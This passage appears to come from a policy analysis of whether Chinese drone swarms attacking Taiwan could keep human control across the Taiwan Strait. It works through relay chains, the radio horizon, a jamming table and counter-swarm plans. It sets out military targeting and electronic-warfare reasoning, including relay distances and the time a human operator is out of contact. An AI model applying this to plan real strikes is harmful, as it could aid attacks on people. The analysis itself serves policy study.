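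The reply is right about cables launched from the mainland but weaker for ships. A vessel 20 km off Taiwan's coast could use ordinary reels, though it would be well within range of the island's missiles. Cables would also suit fighting on Taiwan once troops had landed, and an attack on Kinmen, which Taiwan governs and which lies within 10 km of the mainland.

Distance is a poor argument for letting drones choose fixed targets. Ukraine has tested drones at ranges of more than 3,000 km, over 20 times the narrowest width of the Taiwan Strait. Molloy reports that Ukraine hit at least 15 Russian refineries between January and May 2026. People choose such targets and plan the routes before launch. A swarm sent against a Taiwanese runway or port could work the same way.

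Mobile targets are harder, and Chinese planners care about them. In a 2024 simulation that Ditter summarises, PLA engineer Chen Huijie and colleagues used only unmanned aircraft to blockade an island shaped roughly like Taiwan. One reason they gave was the "widely dispersed, highly concealed, and time-sensitive mobile threats" there. An operator on the mainland would need a link across the water to confirm each one.

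The Russian relay chains, at 150 to 175 km long, would cross the Taiwan Strait at its narrowest point, where it is 130 km wide, and reach 20 to 45 km past Taiwan's coast. Where the strait is 180 km wide, they would stop 5 to 30 km short. Despite the curve of the Earth, a radio signal can usually travel between two aircraft if the distance between them in kilometres is less than about 4.1 times the sum of the square roots of their heights in metres. A relay 600 metres above the mainland coast could therefore reach a drone flying 50 metres above the sea 130 km away.

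Jamming is the larger obstacle. The table uses the earlier example of a 100-watt jammer beside the target and 10-watt control radios, but extends it to an operator 130 km away. It assumes open air and relays in the best positions between the operator and the drone. The drone flies at 100 km/h towards a missile launcher that can drive at 30 km/h.

| Relays in the chain | Contact ends this far from the jammer | Time without an operator | Distance the launcher can drive |
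|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 km | 28 minutes | 14 km |
| 1 | 17 km | 10 minutes | 5 km |
| 2 | 6 km | 3.6 minutes | 1.8 km |
| 3 | 2.2 km | 1.3 minutes | 650 metres |

Without relays, there is a good case for self-directed drones. The drone loses contact with its operator 47 km from the launcher it is attacking, too far for a small camera to pick out the target, so software that steers only the last stretch is no help. Each relay cuts the distance flown without an operator by a factor of about 2.8, and three bring it close to the range at which such software might take over. But the relays would be 6, 17 and 47 km from the jammer. Air defences could shoot at all of them, and losing one would lengthen the gap until it was replaced. Against a jammer ten times as strong, even three relays would leave 22 km without an operator.

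Taiwan might also jam a swarm long before it reached its target. In a 2024 plan for defeating swarms, which Ditter also summarises, Xie Weipeng and two co-authors start jamming when the swarm is 200 km away and concentrate on jamming until it is within 50 km. They target the drones' links to ground stations and to each other. If Taiwan's defenders could do the same, they would disrupt both kinds of link for most of the crossing.

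The long crossing also limits which drones can be used. Zhang and Dong (2025) argue in *UAV swarms and their takeoff method for high-end warfare* that a swarm for a major war must be able to fight at long range, and they recommend fixed-wing aircraft weighing more than 150 kg at take-off. Distance weakens the link, but aircraft of that size have much more room than a small quadcopter for the directional antennas and relay equipment that help maintain it.

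Higher relays could help too. Chen Huijie and colleagues included reconnaissance drones that fly above 20 km, a height they expected most air-defence missiles could not reach. That seems optimistic given Taiwan's Patriot missiles, but an aircraft at that height could stay over the mainland and still have a clear line of sight to drones near Taiwan. A Hoover Institution paper proposes laser links, whose narrow beams are hard to detect or jam. It suggests that one expensive drone could use them to control many cheap ones, each needing only a simple optical receiver. Laser links between aircraft are still at an early stage, and cloud over the strait would often block them.

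Human control is therefore hardest to keep when the target is a mobile launcher on Taiwan, behind strong jamming, and the defenders have shot down the relays. A swarm could still hold fire and send one drone back towards the operator with a picture. But at 100 km/h, a return trip over the 22 km gap would take about 26 minutes, and the launcher might sink a landing ship in that time.
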